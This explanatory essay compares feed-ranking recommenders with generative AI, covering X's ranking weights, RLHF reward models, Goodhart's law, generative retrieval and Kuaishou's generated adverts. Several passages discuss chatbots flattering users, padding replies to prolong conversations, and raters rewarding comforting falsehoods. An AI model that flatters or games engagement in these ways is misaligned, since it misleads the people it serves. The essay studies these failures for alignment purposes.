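# How alignment targets change when AI systems generate content instead of selecting it

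## Background: how feeds and chatbots learn what to show

A recommender, or ranking system, is software that chooses and orders existing items, such as the posts in a social media feed or the products in an online shop. A generator is software that produces the content it shows, such as a language model that writes a reply or a video model that renders a clip. The alignment target of either system is what its builders want it to achieve for users, such as informing them or entertaining them in a way they do not regret afterwards. Engineers can rarely measure the target directly, so they train the system on a signal they can record and add rules, tests and audits to catch cases where the signal is a poor guide to the target. Most of these methods were developed for recommenders, but generators now do part of the same work.

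### How a recommender builds a feed

Amazon deployed the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed soon after. Social media companies mostly didn't adopt them until the 2010s. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives this history in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and argues that the big platforms' systems are far more alike than different. They gather candidate items, predict how the user will react to each, and rank them.

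Gathering comes first because a platform may host billions of posts and has a fraction of a second to respond. In Narayanan's account, a fast, rough filter cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. On X, formerly Twitter, the number is a few thousand, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the ranking code that X published in August 2026. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a search through everyone else's posts. YouTube has long worked in a similar way. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described one neural network for finding candidates and a separate one for ranking them. Engineers call the first stage "candidate generation", a confusing name because the stage only retrieves existing content.

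A trained model then predicts the user's engagement with each candidate, meaning observable behavior such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies, and return visits. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, including the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, or report it. These predictions rely mainly on enormous records of how similar users reacted to similar posts. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates data on more than half a million videos. Individual people are still hard to predict. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

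Ordering requires a single number per post, and a weighted sum supplies it. The system multiplies the probability of each action by a weight for that action and adds up the results:

score = w(like) × p(like) + w(reply) × p(reply) + …

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its weights, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The table below uses newer weights from X's August release, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). The two posts, a friend's holiday photograph (Post A) and an angry political remark (Post B), are invented, as are their probabilities. The sum leaves out the other actions that X counts.

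| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.04 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.05 | 0.2500 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0400 | 0.004 | 0.0800 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 | 0.003 | −0.1296 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00001 | −0.0023 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
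| **Score** | | | **0.0945** | | **0.1970** |

Post B scores twice as high, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and ten times as likely to report it. The higher score comes from replies, without which Post B would score below zero.

The weights in X's code multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have already done. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence on the sum. Many readers of the code divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this mistake.

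X then adjusts the scores in several ways. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. To keep one account from filling the screen, it also reduces an author's second post in the same batch to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%. If the user did not follow the author of Post B, the post's score would drop to 0.148, still ahead of the photograph. If its chance of a "not interested" also rose from three in a thousand to five in a thousand, its score would fall to 0.083 and it would rank second.

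Machine learning produces the probabilities, but people choose the weights and change them often. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by December 2026, and the weight on "not interested" had moved to −55.72. The choice of weights partly reflects the company's view of what its feed is for.

Engineers now set much less of the rest by hand. Twitter's 2023 ranker relied on hundreds of features that they had defined, such as whether a post contained an image, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. Its successor processes the user's history of likes, replies and shares with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. X adapted the network from Grok-1, a language model that the company xAI had released. Nearly the same machinery can therefore rank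 posts or write them. The two uses differ in the set of things the network can output.

### How a language model learns to reply

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. Multiplying those probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text:

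p(text) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The system writes by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it, and repeating. Statisticians call such models autoregressive, and recommenders have used them too. *A Review of Modern Recommender Systems Using Generative Models (Gen-RecSys)* (Deldjoo, He et al., 2024) gives the same formula with items in place of words, to predict which product or song a user will pick next. The range of possible outputs is far larger with words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens. Most are gibberish, and people have written only a tiny fraction of the rest.

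Training on a large body of existing text produces a model that continues text plausibly. Such a model is not yet a useful assistant, because it may follow a question with a second question or with the kind of bad answer people often post. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to make it more useful. RLHF changes the model's policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose its output based on the information it has about the user and the request. For a language model, the policy is the distribution π(y | x), the probability of reply y given prompt x.

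The developer first has the model write two or more replies to the same prompt and asks a person to pick the best one. Raters can compare replies more consistently than they can score them out of ten, because one rater's seven may be another's five.

These judgements then serve to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number, r(x, y). The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring reply y₁ to reply y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

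P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Two replies with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The model can then score replies that no person has read, which is necessary because human raters might supply a hundred thousand comparisons and the next stage needs many more scores than that.

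In that stage the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts probability towards replies with high scores. Left alone, this would push the model a long way from ordinary language, into regions where the reward model has seen no examples and its scores mean little. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving. The quantity that training maximises is

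E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's replies. In the second, π₀ is the model as it stood before RLHF, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible replies, and the result is in nats because the logarithm is natural. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy puts more probability on replies to which the original model gave low probability. The number β is the penalty per nat.

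Suppose that only two replies are possible, that the original model gives each a probability of one half, and that the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The expected reward starts at 0.5. A policy that picks the better-scored reply 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 and has moved 0.37 nats from the original model. With β at 0.5, the penalty for that movement is about 0.18, which leaves 0.72. At 99%, the expected reward rises to 0.99 but the penalty rises to 0.32, which leaves 0.67. The best policy under these settings picks the better-scored reply 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. In general, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), which is the original distribution tilted towards replies the reward model scores highly. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the original model, whether or not those scores are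 right.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and A/B tests

Both procedures replace the alignment target with a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for it. For feeds the usual proxy is engagement, and Narayanan gives the practical reason. A company may want users who are content and still there in five years, but it has no good way to trace that outcome to the choice of a single post, whereas it can see within seconds whether a user clicked on each post. Platforms could also ask people after each item whether they liked it. According to a later paper on feed design from the Knight First Amendment Institute, no platform is known to do this, though some companies survey users on a small scale.

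In RLHF, the reward model's score is a proxy for a rater's judgement, which is itself a proxy for what would help the person who asked. The rater may form that judgement after a minute's reading.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people or systems optimise for it. YouTube, for example, once ranked videos largely by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails and titles that the videos did not live up to. Around 2012 the company switched to watch time. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, point out that two explanations of the switch fit the record equally well: watch time was a better sign that viewers had found something worth finishing, and it also converted more directly into advertising revenue. People still dispute whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better than clicks did.

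Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) provides more direct evidence of the gap on X. Researchers surveyed 715 users about their personal values, then compared each user's algorithmic feed with a feed of the accounts that user followed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. The researchers suggest that this happens because people often engage with what they disagree with, and the ranking counts an angry reply as a sign of interest. Post B in the table above illustrates this. The finding shows that two reasonable measures of what a user wants can favor different posts. It does not establish that stated values are the true target, since people may describe themselves as they would like to be.

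To learn what a change to a system does, companies run A/B tests. They randomly assign users to two groups, show one group the old version (A) and the other the new version (B), and compare the average results. Because the assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. If 60.0% of a million users return the following week under the old version, and 60.3% of another million return under the new one, the gap is more than four times its standard error, and most companies would treat it as real.

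Reading a feed's code can't replace an A/B test. Twitter's 2023 code release showed that its algorithm multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan argued that the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than that, because users' reactions feed back into the ranking, and that only Twitter could know the effect, provided it had run the test. But an A/B test compares two versions only on what the company chose to record. If return visits are a poor proxy, the test will still favor the version that produces more of them.

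### From ranked feeds to generated content

Ranked feeds are still growing more effective. In July 2026, Meta credited better AI recommendations with an increase in the time people spend on Instagram (Mehrotra, 2026, *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*). Systems that generate content have also spread. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large numbers of people began asking it questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and it wrote the answers itself. Generated content later reached advertising and video. Meta trained a language model to write advertisement text, and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou now works with generated clips as well as uploaded ones.

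Recommendation researchers anticipated the shift from selecting content to generating it. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) contrasts traditional recommenders, which filter a large catalogue, with systems that can also produce new items on demand. One example is GeneRec, a proposed system that makes personalised micro-videos and reworks existing ones to a user's instructions. Its output would be bespoke content, meaning content made for one user or a narrow group that few or no other people will see.

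By the time a ranked post reaches a user's screen, someone has written it, usually for more than one reader, and other users have often reacted to it. The ranking model uses those reactions in its predictions. A moderator can remove the post for everyone at once, and a researcher can check who saw it and who did not. None of this is true of a paragraph that a chatbot has just composed for one person. The rewards, safeguards, measurements and audits of the past two decades were developed around recommenders, so we need to ask whether each one can work without a pool of content made by other people.

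## Where selection ends and generation begins

A system selects when everything it can show exists as a finished item before the user's request arrives. If C is the pool of finished items, the system's policy obeys

π(y | x) = 0 for every y outside C

where π(y | x) is the probability of showing y to a user in situation x. A system generates when it produces the content of y itself, and so can show things that were in no pool. Many products do both. A shop's chatbot may select a kettle from the catalogue and then generate the sentence that recommends it.

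### Four changes that usually arrive together

When a chatbot takes over work from a feed, nobody can list all its possible outputs, whereas a recommender with ten million videos has only ten million options for each slot. The reward model that scores the chatbot's replies was trained on almost none of the possible replies, so a flaw in the reward can do more damage than it would in a ranker. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one, also becomes less reliable because those records cover very little of what the new version might write.

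A system that generates content also becomes its author. When a ranked feed shows a false claim about a vaccine, a person posted the claim and the platform spread it, but a chatbot that writes the claim is its only author. This makes it harder to decide what to reward the system for, because rewarding engagement now affects what the content says as well as how many people see it. Users' reactions also become a riskier training signal, since a system that writes its own responses can flatter users.

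A personalised feed gives each user a different sequence of posts, but each post still reaches multiple people. Content generated for one user may never be seen by anyone else, which makes its influence harder to measure and its removal less useful. Goals that concern a whole audience also become harder to meet. Bridging, for instance, means favouring content that people who usually disagree both rate well, so it needs people from both groups to rate the same item.

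Finally, the exchange becomes interactive. A feed already adapts to clicks and swipes, but a conversational system can ask what worries someone, read the answer in that person's own words, and try a second argument if the first fails. Interaction therefore adds more than the other changes to the risk that a system changes what users want instead of serving it.

These changes can occur separately. A telephone menu is interactive even if an actor recorded every message in advance. An image model can generate the picture on a billboard, but everyone who passes sees the same picture. Live video does not fit neatly into the definition of selection, because a platform that sends a viewer to a live stream does not know what the streamer will say next. The output is open, but a person is still the author and everyone watching sees the same thing.

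| System | Open outputs? | System makes the content? | Bespoke? | Interactive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | No | No | No | Through clicks and similar signals |
| Generative retrieval | No | No | No | Through clicks and similar signals |
| Shared feed of AI-made videos | Only when a user makes a clip | Yes, from users' prompts | No | Mostly through clicks; users can also remix |
| Rewritten headline or post | Within the limits of the original | In part | Only if versions differ by reader | No |
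| GeneRec (2023 proposal) | Yes | Some of it | Sometimes | Yes |
| Kuaishou's generated advertisements | Not at the moment of serving | Yes | Shared among similar users | Through clicks and similar signals |
| Chatbot with memory | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

### Generative retrieval is still selection

Generative retrieval uses language-model techniques to build a recommender. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design that most later systems follow. It gives every item a short code and trains a model to predict, one token at a time, the code of the next item a user will want.

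The codes come from the items' content. An encoder turns a video or product into a vector, and the system finds the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a numbered list of reference vectors. That entry's number becomes the first token. The system then subtracts the reference vector, matches the remainder against a second codebook to get the second token, and continues for a few more steps. Similar items get codes that begin alike. In *ZeroGR* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), for example, a pair of headphones has the code (3, 5, 1) and a headset has (3, 5, 4).

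Most possible codes don't correspond to any item. Yang and colleagues put the number of possible sequences in production systems at well over 10¹⁶, of which only 10⁷ to 10⁸ belong to real items, so at most one code in a hundred million is valid. Su, Heldt and colleagues (2026), in *Vectorizing the Trie*, call this the "validity gap" and contrast it with ordinary language, where a sentence doesn't have to match an entry in an index.

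Engineers restrict the model to valid codes with a prefix tree, a branching list of all such codes. Suppose that after (3, 5) the model gives token 1 a probability of 0.5, token 2 a probability of 0.3 and token 4 a probability of 0.2. No item has the code (3, 5, 2), so the tree rules out token 2 and the system chooses between the headphones and the headset. The same device can enforce business rules. Su and colleagues describe a YouTube deployment that limited the model to 20 million fresh videos. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) also describes a looser method, in which the model first generates a sequence freely and the system then substitutes the real item with the nearest representation, so the user still gets something from the catalogue.

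In this field, "generate" can mean selecting existing items. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates videos and authors for push notifications on Kuaishou, but the model outputs codes for existing videos and for people who already post there. Its better selections raised the number of daily active users by 0.181%. Nearly everything engineers have learned about testing and moderating recommenders applies to such a system.

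*LEGIT* (2026) explains that some newer models write a whole page of results, including the layout, in a single pass. Ten slots and 20 million videos allow about 10⁷³ different pages, so almost every page is new. The order of items can also carry meaning. A crime report placed above a story about immigration suggests a link that neither one states. But an ordinary feed can do the same, and each item on the page still has its own maker and record of reactions. The test for selection therefore makes most sense when applied to items, although it then misses whatever the arrangement adds.

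### Feeds of AI-made video and rewritten posts

Vibes, which Meta launched in September 2025, is a feed of short AI-generated videos. The feed works much like any other, even though Vibes looks like a clear case of generation. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes videos "from creators and communities" in a feed that becomes more personalised over time. According to Meta, posts are public and appear in search results and in the feeds of both Vibes and the Meta AI app. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (2025), the journalist Ella Dorn recounts opening the app on a Saturday in October and finding a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes and 12 comments.

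Vibes contains a generator and a recommender, which work at different times. A user asks the video model for a clip, and the model fills in everything the prompt left open, so the two share authorship. Once the user posts the clip, it joins a common pool, where the recommender can use other viewers' reactions to rank it and a moderator can remove it for everyone. Remixing makes reactions slightly harder to count, because each altered copy is a new item with its own likes.

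Feeds of this kind have had mixed success. Meta was testing a separate Vibes app by February 2026 (eWeek, *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora*, 2026). In March, OpenAI said it would close Sora, its own video app, which was using a lot of scarce computing power (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

Rewriting falls between selecting a post and making one. *Meta announces 12th new app of 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's local events app, IRL, which was listed in the App Store in December 2026, will gather event announcements from Facebook and Instagram and reformat them. Meta supplies the presentation, but the band, place and time still come from the organiser. If everyone sees the same listing, this differs little from selecting from an ordinary pool of posts.

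A personalised headline is a harder case. In an invented example, a council approves a bus lane on Mill Road. The system might show a driver the headline "Council takes a lane from cars on Mill Road" and a bus passenger "Faster buses are coming to Mill Road". Both headlines are accurate and lead to the same article, which a journalist wrote and anyone can check. But many people read only the headline, so everything they learn about the story was written by the system. Because the headlines vary by reader, someone who wanted to know what readers had been told would have to collect every version.

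### GeneRec and chatbots with memory

*Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes GeneRec, a single service designed to select, rewrite and create items. One module uses the user's instructions and past clicks to determine whether to generate anything. If so, an "AI creator" makes a new item or an "AI editor" alters an existing one, for example by changing the style of a short video or cutting it into clips for different viewers.

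How far GeneRec departs from a recommender depends on what it does with an item after generating it. The item can enter the common pool and be ranked against human-made items, or it can go straight to the user without any ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest the second route for people who have clearly asked for AI-made content or have repeatedly rejected human-made content. The same video model could therefore supply a public feed through the first route and a private one through the second.

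The proposal also shows a conflict between privacy and scrutiny. A video made from one person's data may reveal something about that person if the system shows it to others. Wang and colleagues call for checks on privacy, safety, accuracy, bias and legality, and suggest a watermark to identify AI-made items. They also raise the possibility of deleting generated items after the user watches them, to prevent reuse in the wrong context. Deletion would limit some leaks but also destroy the evidence of what the user saw.

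A chatbot with memory meets all four tests. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "catalog-bound" recommenders with systems that produce open-ended text over several turns. Its example of a new kind of failure is a travel assistant that recommends the "PalmSky Beach Resort", which does not exist. A prefix tree would stop a generative-retrieval system from making that mistake, but free text has no equivalent because nobody has a list of all true and suitable sentences.

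In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds relevant items in a catalogue and a language model writes the answer around them. This makes a recommended hotel more likely to be real, but the model still generates the reasons for choosing it. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that such text can push expensive products or particular opinions. A conventional recommender can put a high-margin hotel at the top of the list, but it cannot write an argument to persuade a nervous traveller that the hotel is the safe choice.

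Memory makes a chatbot's output much more individual. Two strangers who ask for the boiling point of water will get nearly the same reply, so in practice millions of people can receive the same generated content. But when the prompt includes months of a person's earlier conversations, even a question about where to go on holiday may get a reply that no one else receives.

### Kuaishou's Recommendation-as-Generation

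The most developed attempt to join a recommender to a generator comes from Kuaishou, which has more than 400 million daily users. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes the attempt and reports tests on advertising.

The system gives each existing video content codes for its subject and creative codes for its style, rhythm and mood. A generative-retrieval recommender uses a person's profile and history to predict the codes of a video they would want, which takes about a tenth of a second. In ordinary generative retrieval, a code that matches no item is an error, but Kuaishou treats it as a request for a new video.

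A language model turns the codes into a script that specifies each shot, the camera movement and the pacing. For advertisements, it also receives information about the product, so the product still comes from outside the system. Three agents, all running on one larger language model, then carry out the script. One plans the scenes, one adds speech and music, and one adds subtitles, effects and the invitation to buy. They use separate video and audio tools and may revise the result twice. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the process with a woman aged 25 to 34 who follows baby care and looks for good value. The recommender infers codes from her history, and the agents produce an advertisement to match. Training rewards the pipeline mainly for users' reactions, such as clicks and purchases.

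The agents need about 180 seconds per video, by which time the user has scrolled on. At that speed, one new video a day for each of 400 million people would require more than 800,000 copies of the pipeline running around the clock. Kuaishou therefore makes the videos in the background and stores them in a cache indexed by code. When a request arrives, the system does one of three things:

- If the cache has a video with the right content and style, the system shows it.
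- If only the content matches, the system shows that video and schedules a version in the missing style.
- If the content is missing too, the system shows the video with the nearest code and puts the missing one in the queue.

When serving a user, the system always selects from finished videos. The user whose predicted interest prompted a new video gets an existing one instead, and the new video goes to whoever later matches its code. That may be the same user on another day or a great many other people. The videos therefore fit a type of user more than one person. If a content code has two tokens, as the account of the recommender's training implies, the codebooks of 8,192 entries allow about 67 million codes, far fewer than the platform has users.

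In live A/B tests, Kuaishou compared the system with its older ranking model and its generative-retrieval system. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported that the generative-retrieval system brought in up to 4.2% more advertising revenue than a strong conventional model.

| System | Revenue against the older ranker | Revenue against generative retrieval |
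|---|---|---|
| Generative retrieval | +3.526% | baseline |
| Generative retrieval with better codes | +4.460% | +0.902% |
| Full system with generated videos | +5.462% | +1.870% |

Generated video accounts for at most about half of the 1.870% gain over generative retrieval, though Cheng and colleagues attribute all of it to generation. Their own figures show that better codes produced a 0.902% gain while the system was still choosing from existing videos. The final step added another 0.96% (1.05462 ÷ 1.04460 ≈ 1.0096). Even that is probably not due to generation alone, since the full system also includes a new round of reward training that tunes the recommender. Against the older ranker, more than four-fifths of the improvement came from better selection.

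It is also hard to tell how precise these numbers are, because Cheng and colleagues report no test length, traffic share or margin of error. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) specifies seven days and 5% of traffic per version for other experiments on the same advertising platform. On a platform of this size, a 1% gain is still worth a lot of money, so the result gives advertisers a reason to continue. The test measured revenue, so it does not show whether viewers were better off.

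### A pool that holds every possible text

The definition of selection relies on a pool of finished items. A recommender whose pool held all of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens would still only be selecting under this definition, because any text it showed would already be in the pool.

Let it choose each text with a probability proportional to e^s(x, y), where s(x, y) is the score of text y for a user in situation x. Now set the score to the logarithm of the probability that a language model would write that text:

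s(x, y) = ln π(y | x)

Since e^(ln π) is π, and the probabilities of all the texts add up to one, the recommender picks each text exactly as often as the language model would write it, so a user could not tell the two apart.

Conversely, any ranking rule over the full pool of texts can become a rule for writing one word after another. Suppose the only words are "yes" and "no", every text has two words, and a recommender picks "yes yes" 40% of the time, "yes no" 10%, "no yes" 30% and "no no" 20%. A language model can reproduce this by starting with "yes" half the time and following it with "yes" in 80% of those cases, which gives 40% for "yes yes". The same method gives the other three percentages.

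RLHF fits the same description. A chatbot trained to the optimum described earlier behaves like a recommender that scores all texts by ln π₀(y | x) + r(x, y)/β. The reward model ranks the texts, and the original model, π₀, acts partly as a pool by making gibberish very unlikely. But π₀ only makes unusual texts less likely, whereas a real pool excludes everything outside it.

Selecting and generating both involve choosing, but they differ in how much the choice determines. Picking one video out of a hundred million takes about 27 yes-or-no decisions, and whoever made the video settled everything else about it. Picking one text out of 10⁴⁷⁰ takes about 1,560 such decisions, which is as many as it takes to specify the text word by word. Recommending that text therefore amounts to writing it, because nobody else has contributed anything to it.

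Requiring the items to physically exist would save the definition, since 10⁴⁷⁰ texts could never all exist, but it would not explain why a real pool is useful. A real pool is useful because its items have authors, other readers and often a record of reactions. The pool of all texts contains every lie and every piece of flattery that fits in a hundred tokens, addressed to every possible reader, and almost none of these texts has a record of how anyone responded.

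In practice, the ranker also partly shapes the pool it selects from. Uploaders learn what the algorithm favors and make more of it, as they did with lurid thumbnails when YouTube ranked by clicks. But that influence depends on people, who need time and money to make a video and can decline to make it. Kuaishou's cache removes much of this constraint. The advertiser still supplies the product, but the recommender's predictions now help determine which videos exist as well as who sees them. As such a cache grows and its codes divide users more finely, selecting from it becomes more like generating a video for each person.

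## What the system should be rewarded for

How good a proxy is depends on the target it stands in for. A company that promises to serve its users may mean that it will act on what they do, what they say they like, what they would endorse on reflection, or what is good for them. Optimizing for any of these four targets often leads to the same feed or reply, but the results can differ.

### Four targets for one user

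Nina, an invented user, is training for a half-marathon and has had a sore knee for two weeks. One evening she scrolls through a video feed, then asks a chatbot whether she can run the race on Sunday.

Economists call the preferences people show through their behavior revealed preferences. Nina watches forty minutes of clips in which runners accuse each other of cheating, so a feed based on her behavior will show her more of them. In a survey, she says she would like training advice, which is her stated preference.

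It is harder to observe what Nina would endorse on reflection, meaning what she would choose if she had the relevant facts, enough time to think, and no next clip already playing. She might keep a few of the quarrels, because she enjoys them, and stop after 15 minutes. What is good for Nina is whatever makes her life go better, even if she would never agree. If she has damaged her cartilage, that may mean six weeks without running, and she might refuse to rest even if she knew everything her doctor knows.

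| Target | Feed | Chatbot's reply about Sunday | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | More quarrels | Whatever keeps her asking | Clicks, watch time, length of conversation |
| What she says she likes | Training advice | "You've trained hard, you'll be fine" | Surveys, typed requests, ratings |
| What she would endorse on reflection | A short mix, then a stop | An honest account of the risk | Interviews, later questions about regret |
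| What is good for her | Videos about recovery, or nothing | Advice to skip the race | Her health months later |

Evidence is scarcer and slower to arrive for the rows further down the table. Philosophers disagree about whether the last two rows differ. Some hold that a person's good is just what they would want if fully informed, while others hold that people can be mistaken about their own good however long they think.

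### From clicks to watch time

Around 2012, YouTube switched from one measure of user behavior, clicks, to another, watch time. Suppose YouTube has three videos about sore knees. The first has a lurid thumbnail, and 10% of the people who see it click, but they leave after half a minute. The second teaches a useful exercise in two minutes, and 5% click and watch to the end. The third stretches the same exercise to twelve minutes, and 4% click and stay for seven.

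The lurid video ranks first by clicks but last by expected watch time, with 0.05 minutes per showing compared with 0.10 for the short lesson and 0.28 for the padded one. Ranking by watch time corrects the fault in ranking by clicks but introduces a preference for longer videos.

Gamba and colleagues describe a technical reason for the change, in addition to viewers' satisfaction and YouTube's push to make advertising profitable. Engineers in the field had come to favor behavioral data over ratings because behavioral data are far more plentiful and don't depend on how each viewer uses a rating scale. YouTube could act on all of these reasons without finding out what viewers would endorse on reflection.

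The closest equivalent of watch time for a chatbot is the length of a conversation. YouTube's ranking could reward padding, but uploaders had to add it, whereas a chatbot can pad its own answer or end every reply with another question.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what users do with what they say they like. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users who followed at least 50 accounts and used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

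Participants then read both sets, shuffled together. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also answered questions about its slant, its hostility, and how it made them feel about each side. The newest tweets served as the baseline because they reflect each user's choice of whom to follow.

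The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the baseline in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around their average.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
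| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than 68% of the baseline tweets. The shift of 0.06 in how much people wanted to see the tweets would put the average ranked tweet above only 52% of them. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline. People's behavior therefore favored the ranking, even though their answers showed almost no preference for it overall and a preference against its political tweets.

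Milli and colleagues then tried the second target. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets +1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this drop in tweets from opponents.

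Twenty tweets is a very small pool, and Twitter's ranking had picked about half of them for engagement. Readers might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues point to separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found no significant effect of ranking on polarization. The audit is strong evidence that the first two targets diverge on political content, but much weaker evidence about the third, since an answer given seconds after reading a tweet involves little reflection.

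### An order or a standard

Nina's feed and her chatbot both need a target, but there is an argument that they need different kinds:

1. A recommender has to fill a slot, and everything it could put there already exists.
2. To fill the slot well, it needs only an order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same feed as scores of −7, −8 and −9.
3. A generator can also say that it doesn't know, or decline. If it does answer, it adds a statement to the world that nobody else made.
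4. A reply's place in an order does not settle whether it is true or whether anyone should say it. The best of five false replies is still false.
5. The target for a generator must therefore include an absolute standard, which a reply can fail even if it beats every alternative.

The second premise needs a qualification, because platforms do apply absolute standards to existing content, for instance when moderators remove illegal posts or an app decides whether to send a notification. But platforms can do most of this work separately from ranking, since they can check an item before anyone asks for it. The reply to Nina does not exist until she asks, so either the system has to meet the standard as it writes or something has to check the text before she sees it.

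A more serious objection is that the reward models behind today's chatbots don't contain an absolute standard either. Developers fit them to pairwise comparisons, and in the formula given earlier only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 100 points to every reply to Nina's question changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy that results from training, because all the scores rise equally. So a score of zero doesn't mean "acceptable", and a 2 for advice about a knee can't be compared with a 2 for a poem.

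The scores provide somewhat more than a ranking, because the gap between two scores indicates how often raters prefer the higher-scoring reply. A three-point gap, for instance, means they choose it 95% of the time. Developers can also include a refusal or an "I don't know" among the replies that raters compare. That reply's score then works as a threshold, and the system should decline whenever every substantive answer scores lower. The objection is therefore correct on this point, since comparisons alone can teach a model when to decline.

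But the raters must then apply the standard themselves. If they prefer a comforting falsehood to "I don't know" 73% of the time, the falsehood receives a reward one point higher, and training makes such answers more common. To prevent this, someone has to know that the answer is false and decide that its falsity outweighs the comfort it gives.

Training on comparisons also leaves some rate of failure, even where a standard may forbid the failure entirely. Suppose Nina's chatbot has two possible replies, one honest and one false, which were equally likely before training. The honest reply scores two points higher, and β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.5. The best policy then still gives the false reply about 18,000 times in a million conversations. A wider gap in scores lowers the rate, but raters' mistakes limit how wide the gap can get. If they choose the false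 reply once in a hundred comparisons, the fitted gap is about 4.6 points, which still leaves around a hundred false replies in a million.

So a system that generates content can learn from comparisons, but the judgement of whether a reply is good in itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the raters' instructions, a separate check on each reply, or a written set of principles.

### Wishes in words

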